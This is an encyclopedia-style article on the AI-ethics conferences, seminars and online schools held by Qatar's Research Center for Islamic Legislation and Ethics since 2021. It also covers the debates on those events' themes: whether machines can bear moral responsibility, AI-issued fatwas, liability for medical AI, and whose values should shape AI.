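# CILE's conferences, workshops and seminars on artificial intelligence and Islamic ethics

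## The centre and its events on AI since 2021

The Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) in Doha, Qatar, studies Islamic ethics and applies it to present-day questions in fields such as medicine, migration, politics and the arts. It is part of the College of Islamic Studies at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), a member of Qatar Foundation. Since 2021 CILE has organised or co-organised a series of events on artificial intelligence, at which scholars of Islamic law and ethics have met engineers, philosophers and government officials. CILE and HBKU wrote nearly all the accounts of these events. Some are reports written afterwards, but others are announcements, which show only that an event was planned.

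CILE's best-known format is an international conference on Islamic ethics, which it says it has held "almost annually" since 2013. For its smaller research seminars, a committee selects scholars who have answered a call for papers, and they discuss their drafts in Doha over two or three days, sometimes in closed sessions. The centre also gives public lectures and runs an online school for students and young researchers. According to the notice for one such school, *2024 Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics Virtual Winter School* (2024), the centre also founded the *Journal of Islamic Ethics* and a book series with the publisher Brill, and launched a master's programme in applied Islamic ethics in 2019–2020.

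Mohammed Ghaly, who heads CILE, leads its work on AI with two colleagues. He is professor of Islam and biomedical ethics, with a first degree from al-Azhar University in Egypt and a doctorate from Leiden, according to the biography printed with his *Islamic Ethical Discourse on AI*. Since July 2026 he has also co-chaired the Global Alliance for AI Ethics (GAAIE), an HBKU initiative. Qatar News Agency's *HBKU* covers the alliance's launch in Geneva. The two colleagues are Samer Rashwani, a senior researcher who lectures on scriptural ethics, and Mutaz Al-Khatib, an associate professor of methodology and ethics.

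All these events use some terms from Islamic law. Fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, is the scholarly work of deriving rulings from the sources of Islam, chiefly the Quran and the reported words and deeds of the Prophet. A fatwa is a non-binding answer to a question of Islamic law, and a mufti is the scholar who gives it. Islam has no central authority whose rulings bind every Muslim, so Islamic law often first addresses a new technology when someone asks a mufti about it, and muftis can disagree. CILE (2024) reported a talk in which Ghaly cited fatwas that equate specialising in robotics with making idols. He also pointed out that Muslim engineers of earlier centuries built automata for practical use, including a machine for ritual washing.

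### The seminar of May 2021

The series began with the seminar "Artificial Intelligence: Theoretical Foundations, Applications and Governing Policies", held in Doha on 18 and 19 May 2021. CILE organised it with two technical partners from its own university, the College of Science and Engineering and the Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence, which is a unit of the Qatar Computing Research Institute.

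According to CILE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the notice for the seminar, the organisers wanted to teach researchers in Islamic ethics and neighbouring fields of Islamic studies more about AI. The researchers could then look for areas where AI was relevant to their own subject, coordinate research projects and "eventually" develop an interdisciplinary discourse on AI and Islamic ethics. The seminar was preparatory, and the scholars of Islam came mainly to learn. Learning about AI first fits an old maxim of fiqh, that a judgement about a thing depends on a correct conception of it.

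Half of the programme, titled "Theoretical Foundations & Applications", surveyed the technology. CILE asked each speaker in this half to explain the science to a generally educated audience and then outline the moral dilemmas that practitioners in that field usually face. The ethical questions were therefore meant to come from the engineers' own experience, before any scholar of fiqh had framed them.

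The other half, "Ethical Principles, Guidelines and Policymaking", dealt with existing rules. Speakers were to critically review the principles of technology companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft, of the European Union, and of the IEEE, an international association of engineers that writes technical standards. They were also to cover national policy in China and the United States, which the notice called "AI Superpowers", and in Qatar, the example from the Muslim world.

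CILE listed fifteen speakers. The most widely known was Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford who works on systems of interacting software agents. Ahmed Elmagarmid and Sanjay Chawla came from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, and Aisha Fakhroo and Sinan Al-Obaidi from Barzan Holdings, a company owned by Qatar's defence ministry. The list also included the computer engineers Junaid Qadir and Ala Al-Fuqaha and Barry Solaiman, a legal scholar at HBKU. The other speakers were Fethi Filali, Liaquat Hossain, Mohsen Guizani, Mowafa Househ, Marwa Qaraqe, Tanvir Alam and Ghaly. Ghaly was the only scholar of Islamic ethics among the fifteen, as one would expect given the seminar's aim. In a separate record of the event, CILE also lists as participants Al-Khatib and Emad El-Din Shahin, with Shahin listed as dean of the College of Islamic Studies and acting director of the centre.

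CILE has published conflicting years for this seminar, but it almost certainly took place in 2021. A CILE news item, repeated word for word on a second page, dates it to 18–19 May 2020. All the other evidence supports 2021: the notice, the activity record (which gives opening and closing hours), and a photo gallery that CILE dated 25 May 2021, less than a week after the seminar closed.

CILE called the seminar both "international" and "internal", even within the same notice, so it is unclear which was meant. "Internal" may have begun as a typing error for "International", though it recurs in several places. Either word is defensible. The seminar was a briefing for people in and around CILE's own field, and most of its speakers worked in Doha, but at least one, Wooldridge, worked abroad.

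### The online school of September 2024

By 2024 CILE had a partner from outside engineering, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. The Leverhulme Centre studies the nature, ethics and social effects of AI, drawing on history, literature and design as well as computer science. The two centres ran an online school called "AI and its Ethical Challenges: Religious and Cultural Perspectives" from 24 to 27 September 2024. CILE calls these events winter schools regardless of the month. Undergraduates and postgraduates from any country could apply. The first two days were lectures, and students presented their own research on the last day.

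CILE provisionally announced eight speakers, five of whom spoke at the event: Ghaly, Rashwani, Al-Khatib, Eleanor Drage and Reham Hosny. CILE's later report does not mention Aisha Sobey, Amy Gaeta or Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, but it includes four speakers it had not announced. CILE reported the following programme.

| Day | Speaker | Affiliation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Eleanor Drage | Leverhulme Centre | Regulation of AI, with a practical exercise |
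| 24 September | Giulio Corsi | Leverhulme Centre | Disinformation and democracy |
| 24 September | Mohammed Ghaly | CILE | Human uniqueness, the intellect, the body and accountability before God |
| 24 September | Samer Rashwani | College of Islamic Studies, HBKU | Ethical values in the instructions given to AI |
| 25 September | Kerry McInerney | Leverhulme Centre | "Data colonialism" and the history of empire |
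| 25 September | Reham Hosny | Minia University; Leverhulme Centre | AI, state power and resistance in the Arab world |
| 25 September | Kanta Dihal | Imperial College London; Leverhulme Centre | Myths and stories about AI |
| 25 September | Mutaz Al-Khatib | College of Islamic Studies, HBKU | AI muftis and trust |
| 25 September | Jonnie Penn | University of Cambridge | The history of AI and the case for less computing |

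The division of labour had changed since 2021. CILE's own scholars now gave three of the nine talks and took up questions internal to Islam, such as whether software may issue fatwas. The Cambridge speakers mostly criticised the technology on political and historical grounds. In Drage's session, the most practical, participants compared the values in AI rules from the European Union, the Middle East and large technology companies. They then tried out HEAT, a tool that applies feminist and anti-racist principles to help developers comply with EU rules on high-risk AI.

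Six students presented on the last day. Hisham E. Hasan presented a survey on the ethics of AI in pharmacy practice in the Middle East and North Africa, in which privacy and jobs were among the main worries. Siti Liyana Azman asked why Islamic ethics has had so little place in Malaysia's AI policy although most Malaysians are Muslim, and pointed to constitutional barriers and competition from secular frameworks. Mudassar Baig examined online fatwas about the metaverse, and Nursena Çetingül applied kalam, or Islamic theology, to brain-computer interfaces and free will. Krutika Patel discussed AI-generated art that imagines alternative histories of South Asia, and Mohammed Qasim Khan discussed AI and Islamic revivalism.

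### Human enhancement, April 2025

An afternoon seminar in the spring of 2025 dealt with AI and the human body. Serdar Kurnaz, professor of Islamic law at the Humboldt University in Berlin, spoke on "The Enhanced 'Transhuman Muslim'" at the Minaretein building in Education City, and Rashwani moderated. Transhumanism is the movement to extend human lifespan and abilities through technology, in some versions by moving the mind out of the body.

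Kurnaz worked from hypothetical cases, which CILE's *The Enhanced "Transhuman Muslim"* (2025) summarises. In one, a worshipper uses a brain-computer interface to memorise the Quran for prayer. Kurnaz thought that Islamic law might allow this as a concession, especially for people who do not speak Arabic, but he worried about the loss of the devotional effort that memorising normally takes. In another, a robot leads the prayer. It could recite without a mistake but would lack the intention and ritual purity that the law requires. The third case was an artificial womb, which would spare women the burdens and dangers of pregnancy but unsettle the rules on kinship and inheritance. Kurnaz also asked whether an AI system could bear moral responsibility. He said there was still very little scholarship on transhumanism and Islamic law, and he could point the audience to only two journal issues.

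CILE dates the seminar to Saturday, 20 April 2025, but that date was a Sunday. In 2024, 20 April fell on a Saturday. The year 2025 is still probably right, because one of the journal issues that Kurnaz recommended was the second of its 2024 volume.

### The conference and the book seminar of September 2025

The largest event in the series was "AI Ethics: The Convergence of Technology and Diverse Moral Traditions", held on 28 and 29 September 2025 at the Qatar National Convention Centre. HBKU presented it as a successor to the 17th World Congress of Bioethics, which CILE had organised with the World Innovation Summit for Health, a Qatar Foundation initiative. Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, who chairs Qatar Foundation, and several ministers attended.

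Accounts differ on who organised the conference. HBKU wrote that it "hosted and organized" the event, and Skoltech, one of the partners, gave the same account in *AI Ethics conference held in Qatar by Hamad Bin Khalifa University* (2025). CILE (2025) described itself as the organiser "in collaboration with" HBKU, but in another announcement, *AI Ethics* (2025), it had credited the university alone. The difference matters little, since CILE is part of HBKU. HBKU was the host, and Ghaly signed the welcome message as the conference's chair.

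HBKU's *AI Ethics* programme had six tracks, listed here with their themes: health care (equity, accountability and wellbeing), urban design (innovation, sustainability and social justice), security (governance, trust and ethical limits), education (innovation, inclusion and human oversight), finance (transparency, ethics and accountability) and the future of the workplace (innovation, fairness and human dignity).

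A draft programme from August, also titled HBKU's *AI Ethics*, had twelve parallel sessions and four plenaries. Three of the parallel sessions were on health care, more than on any other field. One session was on harmonising AI principles across borders, and another was on language, culture and bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The opening plenary was "AI Ethics at a Crossroads: Technology, Moral Traditions, and the Future of Humanity". The other three were on armed conflict, the relationship between humans and machines, and dialogue between religious and secular ethics. No title in the draft mentions Islam. In 2021 CILE had wanted to build an Islamic discourse on AI, whereas in this programme the university offered a platform for many moral traditions, religious and secular.

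HBKU later rearranged the timetable. The draft put the plenary on armed conflict on the first afternoon and the religious–secular dialogue at the end of the conference. In the later version the plenary on armed conflict came last, so the two sessions probably changed places. The later programme also has five policy roundtables, three of which covered armed conflict, liability and health care. Another, by invitation only, introduced "policy labs" for regulating technology.

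The opening panel included Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, Dafna Feinholz, who directs work on research, ethics and inclusion at UNESCO, and Munther Dahleh, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, also lists a professor of Islam and biomedical ethics, which is Ghaly's title. CILE had also announced four confirmed speakers: Cansu Canca of the AI Ethics Lab, Aimee van Wynsberghe of the University of Bonn, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim of King Saud University and Kay Firth-Butterfield of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology. In its closing press release, HBKU (2025) singled out the debate on armed conflict, which covered AI systems that support military decisions and the status of those systems under international humanitarian law. The release also mentions recommendations for a culturally inclusive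 framework for AI.

Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology was the strategic partner and its Ministry of Public Health the strategic sponsor. Barzan Holdings, the defence company that had sent two speakers in 2021, was also a sponsor. The partners from abroad were UNESCO, the Leverhulme Centre, the University of Washington School of Medicine, the Russian technical university Skoltech and Scale, presumably the American AI company of that name. The World Innovation Summit for Health and the Doha campuses of Northwestern and Carnegie Mellon universities, all linked to Qatar Foundation, were also partners.

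Some of the visitors stayed in Doha another day for "Seminal Texts in AI Ethics: Author Reflections and Dialogues", which CILE hosted in the Minaretein auditorium on 30 September. Ghaly and Rashwani gave the opening remarks. According to the agenda, HBKU's *Seminal Texts in AI Ethics* (2025), four authors each had twenty minutes to present a book before a discussion with the audience. Aída Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute began with *Artificial Intelligence, Labour and Society*. David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University followed with *Person, Thing, Robot*, and Abootaleb Safdari of Bremen and Aybike Tunç of Ankara responded. Coeckelbergh presented *The Political Philosophy of AI*, about how AI affects matters such as democracy, racism and climate change. Dahleh closed with *Data, Systems, and Society*, and his MIT colleagues Thibaut Horel and Kai Hung responded.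 HBKU's later news item, *CIS Lecture Highlights Diverse Literature in AI Ethics*, confirms that all four spoke.

### AI within seminars on war and scripture

Since then, AI has come up at CILE as one topic within wider seminars. CILE's *War and Armed Conflict Ethics in Islamic Scholarship* (2025) describes a closed seminar with two strands, one on classical Islamic writing about when and how to fight and the other on modern questions, including civilian protection and emerging technologies. CILE first planned the seminar for 26–27 May 2025, according to an earlier call for papers, and then moved it to 16–18 November.

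One evening of the event was open to the public, with a lecture on "AI Weapons and the Future of War Ethics" at the Minaretein building on 17 November from 7 to 9 p.m. The announced speakers were Ghaly, Al-Khatib, Rashwani and Magdalena Pycińska, who teaches at the Institute of the Middle and Far East at the Jagiellonian University in Poland. This account of the lecture relies on CILE's invitation, which gives only the planned date and speakers.

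The same caution applies even more to the seminar "Reasoning from the Scripture", which CILE announced for 22–24 September 2026 in Doha. Its subject was how scholars derive guidance from seventh-century texts on problems that the texts never mention. CILE's *Call for Papers* (2026) mentioned AI in two places. The organisers asked whether challenges such as AI and climate change differ in kind from the *nawazil*, the unprecedented cases on which jurists ruled in earlier centuries. The existing tools of fiqh should be able to handle AI if it is another such case, but may not if it differs in kind. The organisers also invited papers on whether scriptural ethics of privacy and agency can apply to algorithms and surveillance.

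In June, CILE's *Winter School* (2026) also invited applications to an online school on the same three days, with student presentations on the last day. Neither event is confirmed to have gone ahead. In late November 2026, CILE's newest announcements included no report of the seminar or notice of a postponement. They were only calls for papers, calls for applications and a job advertisement, so the lack of a report is weak evidence either way. The centre's two newest calls for papers, from September and October, concern moral education in schools and the ethics of economic life.

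## Can a machine be morally responsible?

The CILE scholars who speak on AI all assign moral responsibility to people, not machines. Their main argument rests on the long-established concept of taklif, a person's accountability before God for religious and moral duties. Islamic law makes 'aql, the human intellect, a condition of taklif, so young children and people who have lost their reason are exempt and commit no sin by missing a prayer.

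Taklif differs from legal liability. *AI and Healthcare Ethics* (Ghaly, El Akoum and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor as answering both to God and to the legal or professional authorities, and a doctor can be at fault before one but not the other. A doctor who performs a procedure that God forbids has sinned even if the patient agreed to it, but most jurists would not make that doctor pay compensation.

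The argument about machines, which Ghaly and colleagues set out briefly, runs as follows:

1. Only a being with 'aql can have duties before God.
2. Mainstream scholars recognise three kinds of being with such duties: humans, angels and jinn (spirits). Animals, plants and inanimate objects have none, even if they behave in ways that resemble human reasoning.
3. The intellect that matters here is a gift from God, and nobody can acquire it as a skill. This premise comes from al-Zarkashi, a scholar who died in 1392.
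4. Engineers can give a machine skills, but they cannot give it that gift.
5. A machine that imitates thinking therefore gains no duties by doing so, and cannot be guilty of neglecting them.

The argument depends mostly on al-Zarkashi's premise that 'aql is not a skill. If it were, a good enough machine might one day have it. Ghaly likewise rules out a robot prayer leader, one of Kurnaz's cases, however well it recites, because the role belongs to a living human who is obliged to pray.

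*Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026) examines machine reasoning and agency through the classical schools of Muslim theology, with some emphasis on the Mu'tazilites. They held that reason can recognise some duties without revelation, whereas the Ash'aris traced duty to God's command. A Mu'tazilite would therefore seem to have more cause to ask whether a machine really reasons. An Ash'ari may conclude that machines have no duties because God has not addressed any commands to them.

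### Robots, idols and the soul

The fatwas against robotics that Ghaly discussed in 2024 extend an old ban on statues of "ensouled beings", meaning humans and animals. Jurists gave two reasons for the ban: people might worship the statues, and the sculptor seems to be imitating God, who alone breathes a soul into a body. Some of the modern fatwas would permit a robot that lacks a body part essential to life, such as a head.

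Ghaly thinks the comparison is poor. Many Muslim-majority countries are full of statues of national figures, and he sees no sign that these are leading anyone to idolatry. He argues that robots descend instead from the old automata, which flourished while most jurists still opposed statues. Al-Jazari, who designed the machine for ritual washing, gave some of his devices the shape of people or peacocks but always described them as tools. The jurist al-Qarafi, who died in 1285, upheld the ban on statues yet built moving figures himself, though he admitted that he could not get them to talk.

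The defence of the engineers is that a robot has no soul and so does not rival God's creation. For the same reason, nobody owes it the protection that ensouled beings enjoy. This protection does not depend on taklif. Animals have no duties, but their owners must feed and care for them, and the crew of a sinking ship must throw the cargo, including any robots, overboard before the animals. Philosophers would call a robot neither a moral agent, which can do wrong, nor a moral patient, which others can wrong.

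### Advice and fatwas from machines

Rashwani was concerned about people who hand moral decisions over to a machine. In his 2024 talk, as CILE summarised it, he accepted that AI has no consciousness in the human sense but pointed out that its instructions reflect deliberate choices by its designers. Anyone who defers to its moral judgement is therefore deferring to designers they have never met, whose choices they may not be able to see. He wanted to keep AI as an aid to ethical reflection. CILE describes his remedy as "restricting AI's role in data collection and fact-checking", but he presumably meant restricting AI *to* those tasks.

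This cautious position does not depend on any theory of the soul. Its weak point is the distinction between facts and values. A system that gathers the evidence for a decision also selects it, and that selection can favour one answer without stating it.

Al-Khatib considered the use of AI in issuing fatwas, a harder case because a fatwa is itself moral guidance. He granted that AI could make fatwas quicker to obtain and open to more people, but he warned of the loss of personal contact, opaque algorithms, biased data and damage to the mufti's sense of responsibility. He said AI could help to spread rulings but should not replace a trained mufti's judgement of the questioner's circumstances. He made its use conditional on human oversight, transparent algorithms, correction of bias and preservation of the human side of the exchange.

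Jordan's Iftaa Department, a national fatwa body, takes much the same view. In *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, it calls AI an auxiliary tool and wants muftis who use it to tell the questioner that the ruling is the product of human reasoning. Dubai's Islamic affairs department went further in 2019 by launching Virtual Ifta, an automated service whose pilot covered about two hundred questions on prayer. According to *Chat GPMufti*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the government dropped the service within two years and turned to more commercial uses of AI, though this is little evidence of whether the service gave good answers.

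### Gunkel's challenge to the categories

All of this assumes that one can establish what a machine is before deciding how to treat it. In *Person, Thing, Robot*, the book he presented in Doha in 2025, Gunkel denies that this works for robots. They are things because they are manufactured, but they talk and interact with people as persons do. HBKU reported only that his talk was about human-machine interaction, so the argument here comes from his writings.

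Gunkel mainly criticises the "properties approach", in which one chooses the quality that makes something a person, such as rationality, consciousness or the ability to suffer, and then checks whether the candidate has it. He replies that philosophers have never agreed on the quality, and that even if they did, it would be an inner state that no outward test could detect for certain. Somebody must therefore decide without proof, and he regards that decision as an exercise of power. In the past, those with that power classed women, children and slaves as things. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which defends a similar view, credits Gunkel with the most thorough treatment of the subject.

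The law seems to offer a way to hold a robot responsible even if it has no mind, because a company can be a legal person without one. But the arguments for and against giving robots legal personhood depend on predictions of its benefits and harms, which Gunkel finds speculative on both sides. He also rejects an intermediate status modelled on Roman slaves, who could manage part of a master's property without being legal persons. Roman law punished slaves for their own crimes, and it is unclear how anyone would punish a robot. The comparison also risks reviving the pattern of master and slave. Ghaly rejects it too, arguing that slaves were human beings with souls.

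Gunkel replaces the categories with an idea from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics comes before any theory of what things are. A person meets something and has to respond to it, and its moral status follows from the response. Gunkel says in his earlier *Robot Rights*, as quoted by a reviewer for LSE, that any other entity is "first and foremost experienced in relationship to us".

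This is mainly a view about moral patients, so it does not directly contradict the claim that machines have no duties. On blame, Gunkel (2020), in *2020*, asks when, if ever, it would make sense to say "It's the robot's fault". Elsewhere he argues that machines that learn open gaps in the usual practice of holding the person behind the tool responsible. This is the more serious difficulty for Ghaly, because the machine may be innocent, as he says, while no person is clearly guilty.

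### Who answers for a wrong ruling?

Suppose a Muslim asks a chatbot whether they owe zakat, the annual alms, on their savings. The chatbot wrongly says no, and they pay none for three years. CILE's accounts of its events do not show its speakers discussing such a case, but one can infer much of what their positions imply about it.

The chatbot has no duties, so it has not sinned. On the usual view, the believer still owes the three years' alms, because a mistaken fatwa does not cancel the debt. Whether they have also done wrong depends on how carefully they chose whom to ask. In medicine, most jurists hold an incompetent physician liable for injuries, but some excuse a physician whose patient knew of the incompetence and agreed to treatment anyway. A believer who knew that no scholar backed the chatbot is in a similar position to that patient.

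If a mufti had used the chatbot to prepare the answer, the mufti would be responsible for it, given Al-Khatib's demand for oversight and the Jordanian rule that the ruling is a human one. A general-purpose chatbot has no mufti behind it, so attention turns to the developer and to Rashwani's point about design choices. A company that marketed its product as a source of fatwas, or knew of such errors and did not correct them, would bear much more responsibility than one that told its users to consult a scholar.

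It is also possible that nobody sinned, if the believer asked in good faith and the company took reasonable care. Islamic law can accept this result, since it does not treat every honest mistake as a sin and excuses a qualified mufti who errs after a proper effort. But the alms remain unpaid, and the poor bear the loss until the believer finds out.

Gunkel would probably pay more attention to how the believer dealt with the chatbot. Someone who asks it a question of conscience and acts on the answer is treating it as more than a reference book. Al-Khatib worries about the same relationship and concludes that a person must answer such questions.

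### Medicine and war

Ghaly has worked out the medical case in more detail than any other. In an interview for The Muslim News' *AI & Healthcare Ethics*, he described an X-ray in which the machine finds cancer and a human eye does not. If the machine is wrong, the physician can say that the machine made the decision. But the machine is not accountable, and Ghaly said a hospital cannot suspend it for two months. He expected some future malpractice cases to be about a data scientist or programmer rather than a doctor.

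At the World Innovation Summit for Health (WISH) in November 2024, he called this a move towards "collective liability", according to WISH's *Humans, not AI, are always accountable for healthcare decisions* (2024). Who would bear the liability depends on the circumstances. The table combines what he and his co-authors wrote with his answers in The Peninsula's *AI-enabled healthcare ethics* (2024).

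| Circumstance | Who would be liable for an injury |
|---|---|
| A recognised authority had licensed the tool | Possibly the authority and not the physician |
| The tool was unlicensed and the patient was not properly informed | The physician |
| The patient knew that the physician had little experience with the tool, and consented | Jurists disagree; the physician may escape liability |
| Nobody can explain how the tool reached its result | Opacity alone does not make the physician "ignorant", if the physician understands the tool's limits |
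| The tool had a design defect | Possibly its designers |
| The data had an unjustified bias | Possibly the data scientists |

Every row ends with a person or an institution. Ghaly also says that physicians choosing between two equally accurate, effective and safe tools should take the more transparent one. Otherwise, they should weigh precision against transparency case by case, perhaps with an ethics committee. For shared liability, he cites a 2004 position of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many countries. He also cites the European Union's 2022 AI Liability Directive, but that was only a proposal, and the European Commission has since withdrawn it.

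Collective liability is a good way to ensure that an injured patient is compensated, but it does less to establish who did wrong. Accountability before God concerns each person's own conduct, and in a long chain of programmers, data scientists, regulators and doctors, each may have made only a small mistake or none. Under Islamic rulings on medical teams, each member answers for their own errors, and a leader who supervises badly shares the liability. These rulings help a little, but they work better in an operating theatre, where people can see what their colleagues are doing, than they would between a hospital and a distant software company.

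Much less material is available on autonomous weapons. *AI Weapons and the Future of War Ethics* (2025), CILE's invitation to its November lecture, raises the question of whether AI can promote peace or will alter "the moral fabric of war". The speakers were to assess AI-driven warfare through Islamic ethics, including its effect on ideas of responsibility and justice. The invitation does not give their conclusions.

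The medical scheme would not transfer easily to weapons, because two of its rows depend on what the patient knew and agreed to, and the people a weapon kills have agreed to nothing. By the taklif argument, a weapon that kills unlawfully is not guilty, so any guilt lies with those who built, ordered or used it. This is not a case for banning such weapons, because one can deny that a robot is a moral agent and still believe, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued, that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers.

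### "Not much intelligence"

*Experts discuss ethical frameworks shaped by AI* (Saleem, 2025) quotes Ghaly as saying at the September 2025 conference that "there is really not much intelligence in these intelligent systems." He added that people had designed them and written their algorithms.

This is wrong about what AI can do. By late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The claim also seems inconsistent with what Ghaly had said a year earlier. He told The Muslim News that AI can outperform humans in many respects and may be "more intelligent, more efficient, more precise". He also praised AlphaFold2 when speaking to The Peninsula. The system predicts the structure of proteins in minutes, work that once took months or years. The point about algorithms is only partly right, because people write the procedure by which a system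 learns but not what it learns from the data.

Perhaps by "intelligence" he meant something closer to 'aql. In that case the remark restates the taklif argument, and no achievement in mathematics could refute it, because skill is irrelevant if accountability depends on a gift from God. Ghaly had made the same point to the WISH audience: "It doesn't matter how smart the machine is."

Other parts of the case are more vulnerable to advances in AI. Jordan's Iftaa Department considers AI unfit to issue fatwas partly because it cannot tell a weaker legal opinion from a stronger one, a claim about ability that a better model could disprove. Al-Khatib's appeal to the mufti's feel for context is also partly about ability, though he could still argue from trust and the need for someone to bear responsibility. If developers answer for a system because they wrote its algorithms, their responsibility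 becomes harder to establish as the system learns to do things they did not foresee.

But because the core of the argument is protected from evidence, someone who does not already believe that God gives humans their intellect has been given no reason to accept the conclusion. Some secular arguments support the same conclusion, at least about moral patients. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites the philosopher Moosavi, who argues that machine learning brings AI no closer to having "a good of one's own".

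### Inner properties or relationships

Gunkel and Ghaly agree that clever behaviour does not settle a machine's moral status. Ghaly holds a properties view, in which the status depends on what God has placed in a being. Gunkel's objections are weaker against this view than against secular versions, because revelation establishes which qualities matter. The scholars also already know which kinds of creature have souls, so they do not need a test for robots. Gunkel could reply that humans still interpret revelation, and that Islamic law permitted slavery for centuries while recognising that slaves had souls.

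Gunkel's own view has problems too. *Robot Rights?* (2020) disputes his starting point, maintaining that social robots are as cold and impersonal as any other machine. It also argues that listing robots alongside slaves and women degrades those people. A sympathetic reviewer of *Person, Thing, Robot* pointed out that deciding how to respond to something already depends on ethical beliefs, and that Gunkel hardly explains what a "relation" is. And if standing depends on how others respond, a person whom everyone despises seems to have less of it. On Ghaly's view, that person's standing comes from God and contempt cannot reduce it.

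Still, many people may already think somewhat as Gunkel does. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites results from Ladak and colleagues suggesting that the public judges the moral status of AI by its behaviour and relationships, without requiring proof that it is conscious. Coeckelbergh, another 2025 speaker, likewise holds that moral status arises from social practices.

Ghaly gives relationships a limited role. He cites a saying of the Prophet that moral excellence extends to all things, and concludes that a virtuous person will treat a robot well for the sake of their own character. He and Gunkel might therefore both tell a child not to kick a robot. They would disagree about a care robot whose owner wanted to scrap it after a family had grown attached to it. Gunkel could treat the attachment as a sign that the robot itself had some claim to consideration. Ghaly would not think that anyone had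 wronged the robot, but he could offer the family his sympathy. Jurists of the Shafi'i school provide a precedent, since they recommended condolences for the loss of objects as well as of living beings.

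## Whose values should guide AI?

CILE's scholars hold that people are responsible for what machines do, so the values those people build in matter. Amjad Atallah, who runs the Qatar Foundation series Doha Debates, thinks the companies making AI now largely choose those values. His series, which is separate from CILE's events, held a town hall in October 2026 called "Should AI be shaped by faith?". Afterwards he spoke to Sheriff (2026), in *Faith, morality and AI*, about whether a system that serves people of many beliefs can or should be morally neutral.

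Speakers at the CILE and HBKU events mostly assumed that AI reflects somebody's values, but they disagreed about what to do about it. Some wanted common rules, some wanted moral traditions to help shape the rules, and others were more worried about who controls the technology.

### Common rules, moral traditions and power

The case for common rules is partly practical. A company can train a model in one country and sell it in many others, and companies have tested products in poorer countries because data rules there were weak. A single set of rules would make that harder.

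Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO came fairly close to this view at the 2025 conference. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and she wanted technology that "preserves human rights", which by definition belong to everyone. But Saleem does not report her saying that the same principles should hold everywhere, and she insisted that people outside the industry have a say. Kaïs Hammami of ICESCO, an educational and cultural organisation of Muslim countries, was more direct. According to ICESCO (2025), he wanted frameworks that respect cultural diversity and "harmonize reference points across nations".

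Ghaly and Ahmad Hasnah, the president of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), want the principles to draw on moral traditions. In an HBKU announcement, Hasnah said that the region's religious heritage put it in a position "to offer humanity alternative ethical frameworks". Two claims could support this. One is that people who have to live with AI should help set its rules, whatever their views. The other is that a tradition such as Islam contains something the existing principles lack, and this claim needs examples.

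Most Muslim theologians, jurists and philosophers thought that work was good in itself, apart from the income. In his 2023 work on employment, Ghaly concludes that a society should therefore not encourage people to be idle, even if machines would make them richer. Nobody could derive that conclusion from a list of principles such as transparency and privacy. Secular philosophers also defend meaningful work, so the idea is not uniquely Islamic.

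Eleanor Drage's 2024 session offered a secular case for local traditions. CILE reported that it drew attention to the "placelessness" of AI legislation, which often ignores cultural and geographic differences. Participants asked whether a global, value-free framework was feasible and who really benefits from AI policy. Some rules can apply across cultures. A ban on secret facial recognition, for example, would mean much the same in Doha as in Cambridge. But rules that seem placeless usually originate in a particular place, as did the EU rules behind Drage's own tool, HEAT.

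Kerry McInerney and Reham Hosny, who also spoke in 2024, focused on power. McInerney compared large technology companies to the old empires, with data as the resource they extract. She extended the criticism beyond the West, arguing that China, India and Israel have used colonial methods for nationalist ends. Hosny described authoritarian governments in the Arab world that use facial recognition and predictive policing against dissent, and activists who organise protests online and evade detection by algorithms on platforms such as Facebook. In *The Political Philosophy of AI*, Coeckelbergh also treats AI as thoroughly political and connects it with older debates about freedom, equality, democracy and power.

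If these three are right, a better list of values will change little while a few companies and governments control the systems. A company can add "dignity" to its principles and carry on as before. This is a serious objection to much of what HBKU proposes. But the critics of power need values too. The tricks that hide a protest from an algorithm can also hide a fraud, and telling the two apart requires a view about justice. Hosny seems to accept this, since she also called for an ethical framework for AI that follows Islamic principles and suits the politics of the region.

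### Dignity and the purposes of Islamic law

The organisers appeal to human dignity more than to any specifically Islamic idea. CILE announced the 2025 conference as a discussion of how AI can "uphold human dignity", and HBKU put the phrase in the title of the plenary on armed conflict. In 2024, Rashwani described justice, dignity and stewardship as the Islamic values that AI should reflect. Muslim writers on AI often use maqasid al-sharia, the purposes that Islamic law serves, as a framework, but the term hardly came up at the events. It does not appear in CILE's account of the 2024 school, or in the overview, draft programme or closing press release of the 2025 conference.

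The usual Islamic basis for dignity (*karama* in Arabic) is a verse of the Quran (17:70) in which God says that he has honoured the children of Adam. Since this honour comes from God, no employer or government can grant it or take it away. Dignity is a good reason to reject some uses of AI outright, but in many disputes both sides can appeal to it. For example, having a robot wash a frail patient may seem undignified, but some patients would find it less humiliating than being washed by a stranger.

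The maqasid, or purposes of Islamic law, are more specific. Classical scholars such as al-Ghazali (d. 1111) inferred from scripture that the law as a whole protects religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. When no text settles a question, a jurist can ask which answer would best protect them. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites earlier research that presents the maqasid to developers as a guide to building fair, safe systems that respect human dignity.

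The fullest version by anyone connected with CILE's events is the work of Junaid Qadir, a speaker at the 2021 seminar, with the ethicist Amana Raquib and other colleagues. Their method, published in 2022, runs roughly as follows:

1. Ask why anyone wants the system at all, before asking how well it works.
2. Work out which of the five purposes it affects, and for whom.
3. Sort each benefit and harm by level. *Essentials* are things that people cannot do without, *needs* matter somewhat less, and *enhancements* make life easier or more pleasant.
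4. Put essentials first, the community before the individual, and the prevention of harm before the pursuit of gain.
5. Forbid a practice that is otherwise lawful if it is likely to lead to serious wrong, a rule that jurists call "blocking the means".

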